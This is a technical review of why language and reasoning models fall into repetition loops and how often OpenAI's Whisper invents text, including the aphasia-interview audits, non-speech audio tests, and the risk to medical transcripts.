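In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to find paths through a network of points. When 0.1% of its training examples went in a circle, its probability of going back to the start rose towards 1 as a loop continued. Without those examples, the probability stayed about the same.

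### Losing the place in the source

Having a source to follow normally limits repetition in translation and speech-to-text models. In Fu and colleagues' experiments with greedy decoding, repeated fragments made up 91.7% of a text-only model's output but only 5.1% of a translation model's. The measure counts any pair of words that recurs, so not all of this is looping. Choosing tokens at random lowered the text-only figure to 15.5%. It lowered the translation figure only to 3.4% and reduced the BLEU score from 0.352 to 0.222. Holtzman and colleagues also expected less repetition in translation, because the source leaves the output less freedom.

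The source only helps if the decoder can track which parts it has already translated. A standard encoder-decoder model keeps no record of this. It has to infer its position from its output so far, and it can translate some parts twice and skip others. Researchers call this the coverage problem. Google Translate's list of countries, which includes Honduras four times and omits others, looks like an example.

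A decoder that loses its place in the source may repeat itself, and the repetition can make its place harder to recover. After the second copy of a phrase, the most recent output is the same as it was after the first, so a decoder that relies on recent words may attend to the same part of the source and write the phrase again. Repetitive input causes a similar problem because 20 copies of a syllable produce similar source vectors, which makes it hard for attention to distinguish the eighth copy from the ninth. A CTC speech recogniser avoids the problem because each label belongs to a fixed slice of the audio.

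The coverage penalty in Google's 2016 system discourages skipping more than repetition, because it caps each source token's total attention at 1. Suppose the decoder gets stuck on the first phrase and a later source token receives a total attention of 0.01. With β at 0.2, that token alone adds 0.2 × log 0.01, or about −0.92, to the score. But if the decoder covers the whole sentence and then repeats the last phrase ten times, every total is at least 1 and the penalty is zero.

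In speech recognition, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, likewise trace repetition to specific interactions between encoder and decoder.

### One word, hundreds of times

Repetition does not always lead to more repetition. Language models repeating a single word often stop after a long run and write something unrelated. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced this to the way transformers treat the first token of a text.

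That token receives far more attention than the others, and researchers call it an attention sink. Attention weights have to add up to 1, and the sink seems to take up weight that a head doesn't need elsewhere. In Llama 2, a language model from Meta, the sink forms in three steps:

1. Heads in the first layer mostly attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it and can only attend to itself, which marks it as the first.
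2. One or two neurons in the next layer respond to this mark by adding very large values to the token's vector.
3. The large values attract attention in later layers.

A long run of one word disrupts the first step. When all the preceding tokens are identical to the current one, the current token gets the same result from attending to them as from attending only to itself, so the model marks the repeated words as first tokens too. Other words in the prompt weaken this effect, but their influence shrinks as the run grows. If attention is spread evenly and the prompt has ten other words, those words get half of the weight after 10 repeats and 1% after 1,000. Yona and colleagues prove that the vector of the run's last token approaches the vector of the same token on its own as the run gets longer.

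Creating such a sink took 450 repeats in the first Llama, 1,000 in Llama 2, 1,200 in a model from the French company Mistral and 4,000 in Llama 3. Switching off the responsible neurons shrank the large values. A more selective correction stopped the failure in the researchers' examples and changed scores on standard tests by less than two points.

In one example, the first Llama model was given a prompt that repeated the word "poem" many times. It wrote the word a few more times, then began a passage about the United States in the 19th century, and ended in a loop about industrialisation and population growth. The repeated input led to the unrelated text, but the loop was the ordinary kind, in which a model repeats its own sentences. Yona and colleagues also note that prompts with repeated words have made ChatGPT output text memorised from its training data.

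This doesn't contradict the feedback that Xu and colleagues measured, because they used at most 100 copies of whole sentences, while the sinks appeared after hundreds or thousands of copies of a single token. Feedback may keep a repetition going until it is long enough for the sinks to disrupt it. The sink explanation is also limited, since some words, such as "dust", produced no sinks in Llama 2, and the behaviour of the first layer was specific to that model. The explanation applies even less directly to Google Translate's LSTM network, whose output changed after only a few copies of a string.

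### Loops in reasoning models

Loops became less severe as language models grew and developers improved the data used to train them to follow instructions. The problem returned with reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Pipis and colleagues tested several reasoning models with public weights on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They counted a response as looping if a 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

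All the models looped at low temperatures, and smaller ones looped more. In one model family, the rate was 76% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and 37% for the one with 32 billion. Harder problems also led to more loops. With greedy decoding, another small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. Overall, it looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the larger model whose output it was trained on. A perfect imitation of the larger model would have looped no more often, so Pipis and colleagues concluded that errors in learning were a key cause.

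They propose that a model loops when the next useful step is hard to identify and repeating an earlier step is easy. Suppose the training data take the easy step with probability p and otherwise the right step, but the model cannot tell the right step from n − 1 others. The best it can do is to divide the remaining probability evenly:

$$P(\text{easy step}) = p, \qquad P(\text{each possible useful step}) = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

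With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the easy step has a probability of 0.3, and each of the five steps that make progress has a probability of 0.14. Progress has a total probability of 0.7 in the training data, but greedy decoding takes the easy step every time because it is the most likely single step. In a path-finding task with these numbers, a small transformer kept moving back and forth between the start and the junction, and reached the goal in only 5.48% of cases. Picking one of the five paths at random would have succeeded in 20% of cases.

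Raising the temperature reduced such loops but did not correct what the model had learned. When the task's training data also included wrong turns, the model at a temperature of 1 needed 67.4 steps on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The researchers acknowledge that path-finding is much simpler than real reasoning, but some real outputs look similar. On one AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how to form a two-letter word, while the larger model could make progress from the same point.

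Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, wrote 700 problems designed to cause loops, including long division, logical paradoxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They counted both repeated digits and repeated statements. The following results are for models from 2025 or earlier:

| Model | Loop rate on the 700 problems |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 62.0% |
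| The same series, 14 billion | 56.3% |
| The same series, 32 billion | 50.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 29.3% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 27.4% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3, 8 billion | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with extended reasoning | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with extended reasoning | 4.7% |

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between model size and looping, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Judging by the table, they could both be right. Larger models looped less within the first series, but the Qwen3 models showed no such trend, and an 8-billion-parameter model with different training looped far less than a 32-billion-parameter one. Training seems to matter more than size.

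Models without reasoning training also repeated digits, often in 15–25% of their answers, but seldom repeated statements. In reasoning models, repeated statements often followed a series of failed attempts that began with "But" or "Wait". The models restated the same ideas in different words before they began to repeat themselves exactly. Once the loop started, attention concentrated on the attention sink and the most recent tokens, which were already repetitive and so made further repetition more likely.

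Neither scale nor later training had eliminated looping by 2025, but it had become rare in the best models on more typical tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 did not loop on any of the 2025 AIME problems or on a set of graduate-level questions. Their loops on the 700 problems were almost all runs of digits, in tasks that require long, exact calculations.

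## What does Whisper invent, and how often?

Whisper sometimes adds invented sentences to transcripts of speech, and it often produces text for recordings that contain no speech. Published hallucination rates range from about 1% to almost 100%, mostly because researchers chose different recordings and defined hallucination differently.

### Interviews with 437 people

The 1% figure comes from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). The study used AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The interviewees talk about their lives, describe pictures and retell fairy tales. Each recording comes with a human transcript. The licence allows only research use, so the recordings are unlikely to be in Whisper's training data.

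The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of English speech into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, averaging 10 seconds. They sent every segment to OpenAI's Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023, with the language set to English and all other settings at their defaults.

The researchers looked for hallucinations by comparing Whisper's April and May transcripts of the same recordings, because invented text tended to change between runs while text based on the recording stayed much the same. In one segment, the speaker talks about picking up bread and peanut butter. Both transcripts begin with a slightly wrong version of this, but the April one continues with softened butter in a mixing bowl and the May one with sticks dipped in egg wash. A program selected segments where the two transcripts differed by several tokens and Whisper's was longer than the human transcript, and the researchers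 then reviewed those segments by hand.

The researchers confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4% of the total. Some segments had hallucinations in only one of the two runs, so 312 transcripts were affected, about 1.2% of all transcripts. Both figures are probably too low, because the method misses inventions that were the same in both runs. The researchers also left out transcripts that switched to another language, since it takes more work to tell whether the speaker had switched too. Apart from the invented parts, the transcripts were often highly accurate.

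Koenecke and colleagues then sorted the inventions by content and found that 38% of the 312 transcripts contained at least one of three kinds of harm:

| Kind of harm | Share of the 312 transcripts | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetuation of violence | 19% | Physical violence or death, sexual innuendo, stereotypes about groups |
| Inaccurate associations | 13% | Invented names, places, relationships and health conditions |
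| False authority | 8% | The language of YouTubers and newscasters, thanks to viewers, web addresses |

One speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly but then added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". Another speaker broke off after saying that Cinderella danced with the prince, and Whisper added "Thank you for watching!"

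These categories describe what the text says, and the study did not check whether any transcript had harmed someone. The invented illness is the more dangerous of the two examples because readers might believe it, whereas most would recognise "thanks for watching" as a mistake. Many of the other 62% were repetition loops or harmless additions.

### The retest of December 2023

In December 2023, the researchers ran the 187 segments again, and only 12 still produced hallucinations. They attribute the improvement to changes that OpenAI made to Whisper in late November.

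Some of the drop would have happened without any change to Whisper. The researchers had picked these segments because Whisper had failed on them, and the failures were partly random, so a third run was likely to produce fewer. But chance alone can't explain a drop to 12. The totals of 187 segments and 312 transcripts imply that 125 segments had failed in both earlier runs, and an unchanged system should have failed on many of those again.

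The retest also included a random sample of 250 segments from the full set. One of them had a hallucination that had not occurred in the spring, an invented question about friends going to see someone called Dorothy Maxwell. The update reduced the problem on these recordings but did not eliminate it.

The researchers sent the same 187 segments to speech-to-text services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and found no comparable hallucinations. This shows that a system could process these recordings without inventing text. It is weaker evidence of how often the other services hallucinate, because the researchers chose segments on which Whisper had failed. A fair comparison would also need segments on which the other services were most likely to fail.

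### Aphasia and pauses

Whisper hallucinated on 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.019). The gap remained when the researchers matched the groups by age, gender, race, education and first language.

The segments differ in length, however. Those from people with aphasia last 15.5 seconds on average and contain 12 words, while the others last 7.8 seconds and contain 16 words. These averages make it possible to express the same hallucinations in other units:

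| | With aphasia | Without aphasia |
|---|---|---|
| Segments with a hallucination in either run | 92 of 5,335 (1.7%) | 95 of 7,805 (1.2%) |
| Such segments per hour of recording | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Such segments per 1,000 words spoken | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Whisper invented text less often per hour for the group with aphasia, but much more often per word. The rate per word seems more relevant to the speakers, because someone with aphasia takes longer to say the same thing and gets more invented text while saying it.

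Koenecke and colleagues suspected that long pauses were part of the reason. They used a voice activity detector, a program that marks which parts of a recording contain speech, and found no voice in 41% of the average segment from people with aphasia, compared with 15% for people without it. Segments that led to hallucinations had slightly more time without a voice than other segments from the same group, at 42.4% against 40.6% for people with aphasia and 16.2% against 15.4% for people without it.

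They also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a hallucination when the others stay the same. The coefficient for the share of time without a voice was 0.951. Going from 15% to 41% therefore multiplies the odds by

$$e^{0.951 \times (0.41 - 0.15)} \approx 1.28$$

Aphasia multiplied the odds of a hallucination by about 1.44 in the same model, although the evidence for that number was weaker. Pauses seem to account for some of the difference between the groups, but not all of it. Whisper also hallucinated more often on segments with more words, perhaps because a longer transcript gives it more chances to go wrong.

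### A second audit, published in 2026

In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial services, including Whisper, again using AphasiaBank. All five had also worked on the first study. The paper appeared in June 2026, but the transcripts date from October 2023, so the results describe the services as they were then.

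All six services made more errors with speakers who had aphasia. Whisper's word error rate was 14% for them and 6% for the control group. Rev AI did best, with 12% and 6%, and Microsoft did worst, with 17% and 9%. Across the services, the error rate was 13% for people with fluent aphasia, who produce whole sentences but with wrong words or sounds, and 21% for people with non-fluent aphasia, who struggle to produce words.

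The result also depends on how the auditor cleans the text before comparing it. If a speaker with aphasia says "H- h- he he wanted to", a transcript can keep the false starts or give only "He wanted to". Averaged over recordings, Whisper's error rate for people with aphasia was 57% against the unedited human transcripts and 23% after the most thorough cleaning, which removes filler words, fragments and repetitions. Whisper's error rate was lower than that of Amazon's service against the unedited transcripts but higher after the most thorough cleaning. Mei and colleagues asked six people with aphasia which version they wanted, and all six chose the most thoroughly cleaned one.

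To find hallucinations, they used several automatic scores to pick the 1,198 most suspicious of 6,185 recordings, then checked those by hand. They found hallucinations in Whisper's output for 56 recordings, or 0.9% of the full set, and none from the other services in the files they examined. Whisper's true rate could be higher, since nobody checked the remaining recordings. In 35 of the 56 cases, Whisper had written in a language other than English, which the first study did not count. Another 16 contained YouTube captions or website text unrelated to the recording.

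The second audit found 0.7 segments with hallucinations per hour of recording, compared with 4.7 in the first. The percentages of segments with hallucinations, 0.9% in the second and 1.4% in the first, are closer because the second audit used longer segments. Each contained everything the interviewee said in one turn and lasted about 48 seconds on average. Whisper may have improved between May and October 2023, or the second audit may have missed more hallucinations. The two studies' methods differ too much to tell which.

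The gap between the groups was much wider this time. People with aphasia accounted for 53 of the 56 hallucinations, about 1.1 per hour of recording compared with fewer than 0.1 for the control group. Here their rate was higher per hour as well as per word. A larger share of time without speech was again associated with more hallucinations.

Mei and colleagues also edited 241 recordings in seven ways and sent them to Whisper in February 2024. Whisper produced significantly more hallucinations when there was loud noise throughout the recording or when the recording was cut off mid-sentence. In the cut-off recordings, it often added a word or two to continue the sentence. Ten seconds of silence at the start had no significant effect. With so few recordings, the test could have missed a moderate effect, and it did not cover pauses in the middle or at the end of a recording.

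### Recordings without speech

If a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty and any words in the output are invented, so researchers can test hundreds of thousands of recordings without a human transcriber. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 such files. Most came from AudioSet, a collection of ten-second clips from YouTube, and about 9,300 were artificial noise or silence. They removed every file labelled as speech, human voices or singing. They also removed all music, because the labels did not reliably separate songs from instrumental pieces.

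Whisper wrote words or numbers for 121,378 files, or 40.3%. About 9% of these outputs contained loops. Whisper also used a few phrases again and again. The ten most common outputs made up half of all the hallucinations:

| Output | Share of hallucinations |
|---|---|
| thank you | 24.8% |
| thanks for watching | 10.3% |
| so | 3.8% |
| thank you for watching | 2.6% |
| the | 2.5% |
| you | 2.2% |
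| oh | 1.8% |
| okay | 0.9% |
| i'm sorry | 0.8% |
| oh my god | 0.7% |

Further down the list, "i'm not sure what i'm doing here" appeared about 650 times, and a credit to a subtitling community about 560 times. About 40,000 outputs occurred only once, and a few of these were obscene threats. "Meow" made up 0.5%. That output has some basis in the source if the recording was of a cat, but it is still not a transcript of speech.

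How often Whisper wrote text varied only moderately with the kind of sound, from 31% of clips of background sounds to 49% of clips whose source was ambiguous. Animal sounds led to loops about twice as often as most other sounds.

Length mattered much more. Barański and colleagues took 200 sounds and cut or repeated them to fixed lengths:

| Length | Files with a hallucination | Share of these hallucinations among the 30 most common outputs |
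|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 52.1% | 84.2% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% | 47.1% |
| 20 seconds | 27.4% | 47.5% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% | 84.6% |

Whisper produced text for 70.5% of these 200 sounds at their original lengths, well above the rate for the full collection. The sample was evidently not typical, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the rates themselves. Whisper hallucinated most on very short and very long files, where it mostly used its stock phrases. Only 18% to 31% of the hallucinations at a new length matched its output for the original file, so the sound alone does not determine the text.

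### Speech with noise or silence around it

Because many recordings contain stretches without speech, Barański and colleagues added non-speech sounds to 80 spoken recordings, each about 10 seconds long, that Whisper had transcribed correctly. They put the sounds before the speech, after it or on both sides, and sometimes under it as well, producing 416,000 combinations in all. A program then checked Whisper's output for loops and for phrases from a list of common hallucinations.

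The program found hallucinations in 0.3% of the files when clean speech had one second of added sound. The rate rose to 11.9% with ten seconds, 27.8% with twenty and 44.5% with thirty. Whisper had transcribed the same speech correctly without the added sound, so the sound must have caused these failures. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the correlation with pauses in the aphasia interviews, although most of the added stretches were far longer than a normal pause.

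Averaged over the lengths, silence caused hallucinations in 17.1% of files, compared with 21.1% for other sounds. After silence, about two thirds of the hallucinated transcripts contained stock phrases, while after other sounds about 80% contained loops. All these rates exclude inventions that were neither a loop nor on the list.

This result conflicts with the experiment by Mei and colleagues, in which ten seconds of silence at the start made no significant difference. They tested one position and one length on OpenAI's online service, while Barański and colleagues ran large-v3 themselves and averaged over several positions and lengths up to 30 seconds.

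### Rates of 87% and nearly 100%

Other tests of large-v3 on non-speech recordings gave much higher rates than 40%. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, report 86.9% on 26,963 clips. Some clips have labels for speech, music or human sounds, but these can't explain the high rate, because removing them from the part of the test set where this was possible lowered the rate only from 75.0% to 73.6%.

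*Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) reports that Whisper produced text for 99.97% of the clips in UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 street sounds of up to four seconds each. Only about three clips got the correct, empty transcript. Most of the invented text was short. For 55.2% of the clips the output was just "so", and in 8.5% of cases it was longer than five tokens. A CTC speech recogniser, which labels slices of sound, produced text for 13.5% of the same clips.

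Two other groups tested large-v3 on UrbanSound8K and got different results:

| Source | What counted as a hallucination | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Any text | 99.97% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Output that meets at least one of two conditions for passing Whisper's filter | about 96% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* | Any text left after filtering by the no-speech probability | 76% |

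The filter is a rule in OpenAI's software for discarding output when a recording probably contains no speech. It uses two numbers. One is the probability p that Whisper gives to the no-speech token, and the other is the average log-probability ℓ of the tokens in the output, which measures how confident the model was in the text. Aparin and colleagues count a hallucination whenever

$$p < 0.6 \quad \text{or} \quad \ell > -1.0$$

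Suppose Whisper writes "so" with an average log-probability of −0.5 and a no-speech probability of 0.8. The text meets the no-speech condition for removal but not the log-probability condition, so it stays and counts as a hallucination. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala describe a rule that discards any output with a no-speech probability above 0.6, so they would not count it.

Aparin and colleagues measured a rate of 67% for the small version of Whisper on these same clips, while Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala measured 12%. The choice of rule probably also explains this larger disagreement. Both groups found that large-v3 did worse than the small version on UrbanSound8K, although large-v3 is more accurate on speech.

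*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026), a preprint from the Malaysian company Scicom, tested large-v3 on 42 recordings of the faint background noise of an empty room. The model wrote words for 61.9% of them, and it wrote something for all of them if punctuation is counted. On 1,168 clips of other non-speech sounds, it wrote words for 89.9%. A faster version of Whisper, large-v3-turbo, did slightly better on both sets but was much more prone to loops. When a speaker repeated a word or phrase a known number of times, large-v3 almost never wrote extra repetitions, but turbo wrote at least 18 times too many in the worst 5% of cases.

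### Why 1%, 40% and 100% do not conflict

The 1% is a share of sentence-length recordings of speech. The 40% is a share of recordings without speech, and counts only outputs with words or numbers. The figure near 100% is also a share of recordings without speech, but it covers only short street sounds and counts any text. None of these figures is the chance that a meeting transcript contains an invented sentence.

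A system can have a low overall hallucination rate and still have a high rate on silence. Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that a collection has 1,000 segments and 20 of them contain no speech. If Whisper hallucinates on 40% of those 20 and on 0.5% of the other 980, the total is 8 + 4.9, or about 13 segments. The overall rate is 1.3%, but most of the hallucinations come from the 2% of segments without speech.

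The way a collection divides its recordings therefore strongly affects how often failures appear. Zolkepli searched 8,000 clips from each of seven collections for obvious failures, meaning a token repeated at least six times in a row or words where a voice activity detector found no speech. In AudioSet, 54.7% of clips showed one of these signs. In GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube but cuts its clips to contain speech, the figure was 0.41%. It was 2.9% for recorded meetings and 0.01% for carefully selected read speech. Someone who tests a system only on such read speech will conclude that it hardly ever hallucinates.

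The studies also differ in what they count as a hallucination. Koenecke and colleagues counted one only if two runs differed by several tokens and a person then judged it to be a hallucination. An extra "so" at the end of a sentence would not have counted, although "so" makes up more than half of the hallucinations on street sounds.

### From one segment to an hour

A rate of 1% per segment sounds small, but a long recording has many segments. If each segment has a probability p of a hallucination, and the segments are independent, the chance of at least one in n segments is

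$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

An hour contains 360 ten-second segments. If each has an independent 1% chance of containing a hallucination, the chance that none does is 0.99^360, or about 2.7%. The chance that at least one does is therefore about 97%, and the expected number of such segments is 3.6.

Independence means that a hallucination in one segment doesn't change the chance of one in another segment of the same recording. That assumption is probably wrong, because background noise and a speaker's habit of pausing usually last for the whole recording, so hallucinations should cluster in some recordings. In an extreme case, one recording in ten has a hallucination rate of 10% per segment and the other nine have none. The average is still 1%, but only about 10% of hour-long recordings contain a hallucination, and those that do contain about 36. Averaged over all recordings,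 the expected number per hour is 3.6 with or without independence.

The 1% rate may also not apply to long files. In the aphasia study, Whisper received each sentence separately, but it processes a long file in 30-second windows, at least 120 per hour. A rate of 1% per window would give a 70% chance of at least one hallucination in an hour of audio, but none of these studies measured the rate per window.

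### Medical records

Hospitals have used software built on Whisper to write up conversations between doctors and patients. Garance Burke and Hilke Schellmann investigated this for the Associated Press in October 2024. Mei and colleagues cite the investigation's figures that more than 30,000 clinicians in 40 health systems had used one product, Nabla, and that it had transcribed over 7 million visits. Schellmann also co-wrote both aphasia studies, so the investigation and the studies are not fully independent.

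Those figures show only how many visits a hallucination could affect. Multiplying 7 million by 1% would not give a useful estimate of how many it did affect, because a visit contains many segments, a consultation differs from a research interview, and a product built on Whisper can check or change the text before a doctor sees it. An audit would have to compare the product's notes with recordings of real visits.

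The interviews do show what such an error could look like. One speaker described falling ill with a serious virus. Whisper added that the speaker took no medication, and then that they took "Hyperactivated Antibiotics". A doctor would notice that this drug doesn't exist, but an invented dose of a real drug would be much harder to spot.

People with aphasia have particular reason to worry about this. They are often stroke patients, so they are likely to see doctors, and they often have difficulty writing and typing, which leaves them fewer ways to correct a record. Mei and colleagues surveyed seven people with aphasia about speech-to-text software. Five used it often or frequently, and six said it worked moderately or very well for them. After seeing examples of Whisper's inventions, all seven said hallucinations concerned them.

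## Why does a speech-to-text model write words nobody said?

Suppose someone leaves a recorder running while everyone in a meeting goes out for coffee. One of Whisper's 30-second windows then contains only silence, so its correct transcript is empty, but Whisper may still write "Thank you for watching". This error can arise at several stages, the earliest of which is the preparation of the training data.

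### Captions that match no speech

Radford and colleagues cut the training audio into 30-second segments and paired each one with the part of the transcript that falls within the same 30 seconds, so the paired text can include words that nobody speaks. For example, a video might end with music while a caption reads "Subtitles by the Amara.org community", a credit to volunteers on a subtitling website. Training on that music and caption together makes the model more likely to output the caption for similar music.

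OpenAI's filters could easily miss such a caption. One filter looked for signs that another speech recogniser had written the transcript, such as missing commas or all capitals, but a person types a credit like any other sentence. Another filter reduced the number of near-duplicate transcripts, but thousands of otherwise different transcripts can end with the same credit.

Whisper's output for noise suggests that many captions that did not match the audio stayed in its training data. Barański and colleagues found "thanks for watching", the Amara subtitle credit and "transcript emily beynon" among the 30 phrases it most often invented, which they take as a sign that Whisper learned from video captions. The Amara credit is the strongest evidence of mismatched captions because hardly anyone reads a subtitle credit aloud, so almost every training window that contained one must have paired it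 with the wrong audio. Whisper could have learned "thanks for watching" from accurate captions, since people do say it in videos.

Koenecke and colleagues also cite a report that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos as training text for GPT-4. This is weaker evidence because it concerns how OpenAI used Whisper after training it.

Mismatched captions explain the wording of many inventions well, but their effect on the number of inventions is less certain. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* caused hallucinations in other models by mismatching their training transcripts, and brief training on transcripts without speaker names stopped Whisper from inventing names. But measuring how much mismatched captions contribute to the text Whisper invents during silence would require training the same model on a cleaned copy of its data, and OpenAI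 has not published that data.

### A confident phrase over silence

Whisper's encoder produces 1,500 vectors for the coffee break, as it does for any window, but none of them favours a particular word. The decoder's probabilities then mostly reflect the text that accompanied similar windows in training. An end token at the first step would leave the transcript empty, but if "Thank" is slightly more probable than the end token, greedy decoding writes "Thank", and the rest of the phrase is easy to predict.

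OpenAI's no-speech filter checks the text only after the decoder has written it, so it can't stop the decoder from inventing words. It also keeps any text with an average log-probability above −1.0, a threshold that stock phrases easily pass.

Suppose the most likely first token is "Thank", with a probability of only 0.2. The next four tokens ("you", "for", "watching" and the end token) have probabilities of 0.95 each, because the phrase is so common. The average log probability is (ln 0.2 + 4 × ln 0.95) / 5, or about −0.36, which is similar to the score for clear speech. This is well above the −1.0 cutoff, so the software keeps the sentence even if the no-speech token had a probability of 0.99.

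Aparin and colleagues report that hallucinations often pass both of Whisper's checks, with a high average log probability and a surprisingly low no-speech probability. Mismatched captions may also lower the no-speech probability, because a silent window paired with a caption trained Whisper to write the caption instead of the no-speech token.

An experiment by Barański and colleagues supports the idea that the decoder's preference for common phrases matters. They transcribed recordings of speech with added noise, using the same model and changing only the number of candidates in the beam search. The share of files with a detected hallucination rose from 19.5% with one candidate to 28.2% with five. They also give the shares of these hallucinations that contained stock phrases or loops, and multiplying the figures gives the rates for all files:

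| Candidates in the search | Files with a stock phrase | Files with a loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 13.1% | 17.1% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 15.2% |

A wider search finds text that the model assigns a higher probability. Here, it tripled the number of stock phrases but hardly changed the number of loops, so the two seem to have partly different causes.

Koenecke and colleagues had suspected Whisper's language modelling for two other reasons. Its invented text changed between runs even with the randomness setting at its minimum, and other companies' services invented nothing comparable on the same recordings. Neither observation isolates language modelling as the cause, because the variation could come from elsewhere in OpenAI's service and the competing systems also had different training data. The researchers believed at the time that hallucination was specific to OpenAI, but later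 tests found invented words in other companies' recognisers.

### Invented text as context

Whisper then moves to the next window, and the decoder can receive "Thank you for watching" as the preceding text. Radford and colleagues included this feature so that earlier text could help with unclear audio. In training, they sometimes supplied the preceding text, but they took it from the transcript and never from Whisper's own output, so Whisper was never trained on context that it had invented.

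If the meeting has resumed, clear speech can get the model to transcribe the recording again. If the room is still empty, the invented sentence is the only text in the model's context, and the model is more likely to write a phrase that already appears there.

There is little evidence that text from earlier windows contributes to hallucinations in later ones. Barański and colleagues noticed that hallucinations became much more common once a file exceeded 30 seconds, the length of one window. They suspect that the extra rules Whisper's software applies to longer files are responsible. But adding 30 seconds of noise after a ten-second sentence also creates a second window with no speech, which could cause a hallucination even if the earlier text had no effect. Transcribing the same files with and without giving the model the earlier text would separate the two explanations.

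### When parts of the speech are missing

Silence within speech also causes errors, as the link between pauses and hallucinations in the aphasia interviews suggested. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, from April 2026, directly tested the effect of missing sound on nine recognisers. It used about 26,470 recordings of people in the United States reading set sentences, with up to 30% of each recording replaced by silence in several chunks. It counted the inserted words and sorted them into loops, function words such as "the", and words that changed the content.

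Five of the nine recognisers use a large language model as the decoder. An audio encoder turns the recording into vectors, a connector converts these into the form the language model uses for its tokens, and the language model writes the transcript. Whisper's decoder learned to write from transcripts, whereas these language models had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text.

The results with 30% of the audio masked were as follows:

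| Recogniser | Decoder | Inserted words | Share in loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | None (CTC) | – | under 2% |
| Whisper-small | Trained on transcripts | 51,797 | 86% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | Trained on transcripts | 10,365 | 35% |
| Qwen3-ASR, 1.7 billion parameters (Alibaba) | Language model | 1,353 | 3% |
| Canary-Qwen, 2.5 billion (Nvidia) | Language model | 4,552 | 30% |
| Granite-Speech, 2 billion (IBM) | Language model | 7,689 | 49–57% |
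| Granite-Speech, 8 billion (IBM) | Language model | 10,187 | 49–57% |

The range for Granite-Speech covers both sizes. Qwen3 stayed below 4% in every test of this kind.

Whisper-small and wav2vec 2.0 had almost the same word error rate on these recordings, 57.8% and 58.9%, but failed in different ways. More than half of wav2vec's insertions were phonetic garble. Because it is a CTC model, it has no feedback from its earlier output to sustain a loop. The researchers conclude that loops come from the decoder, which fits the results and the design.

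The counts are a poor guide to how many recordings failed, because one runaway transcript can contain hundreds of insertions. Whisper could write up to 440 tokens per recording. At roughly one word per token, about 100 recordings that looped to the limit, or 0.4% of the total, could account for all of Whisper-small's roughly 44,500 looped words. The real number of failures is probably higher, since some loops will have been shorter.

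The language-model recognisers could output at most 256 tokens, a lower limit than Whisper's, which reduces their counts somewhat but can't explain the whole 38-fold gap between Whisper-small and Qwen3. The gap is about 8-fold for Whisper-large-v3, which is closer to Qwen3 in size. Whisper and Qwen3 also learned from different data, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the decoder's effect from that of the training data.

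Using a language model as the decoder does not prevent loops either. Multiplying the counts by the shares gives at least 3,700 looped words for each Granite model and about 3,600 for Whisper-large-v3, even though Granite had the lower limit.

Inserting silence at a random point without removing any speech had similar effects. Loops made up 57–60% of Whisper-small's insertions, 31–43% of Granite's and under 4% of Qwen3's. The effect on a particular recording is hard to predict. The researchers also added silence to recordings in a second collection, Common Voice, equal to 75% of each recording's length. Whisper-large-v3's inserted words rose from 0.8% to 22.1% of the correct transcript for speakers with an accent from England, and fell from 9.6% to 2.6% for speakers with an Indian accent.

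The 9.6% comes from unaltered recordings, so loops also occur when no audio is missing. Whisper-large-v3 inserted 495 words in 511 recordings by speakers with an Indian accent. One transcript became "the 1st day of the 1st day of the 1st day of". Two transcripts like this could account for most of the 495 words, and the 95% confidence interval for the group's word error rate is correspondingly wide, from 9% to 44%. This is too little evidence to conclude that Whisper-large-v3 generally loops on Indian accents.

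### Does compressed audio cause loops?

The researchers attribute the difference between Qwen3 and Granite to audio compression, which is how much the recogniser condenses the recording before the language model receives it. Granite passes its encoder's output through a Q-former, a small network that condenses many vectors into a few. The share of loops rises with the researchers' compression ratings, from 3% for Qwen3 (low) to 30% for Canary (medium) and about half for Granite (high).

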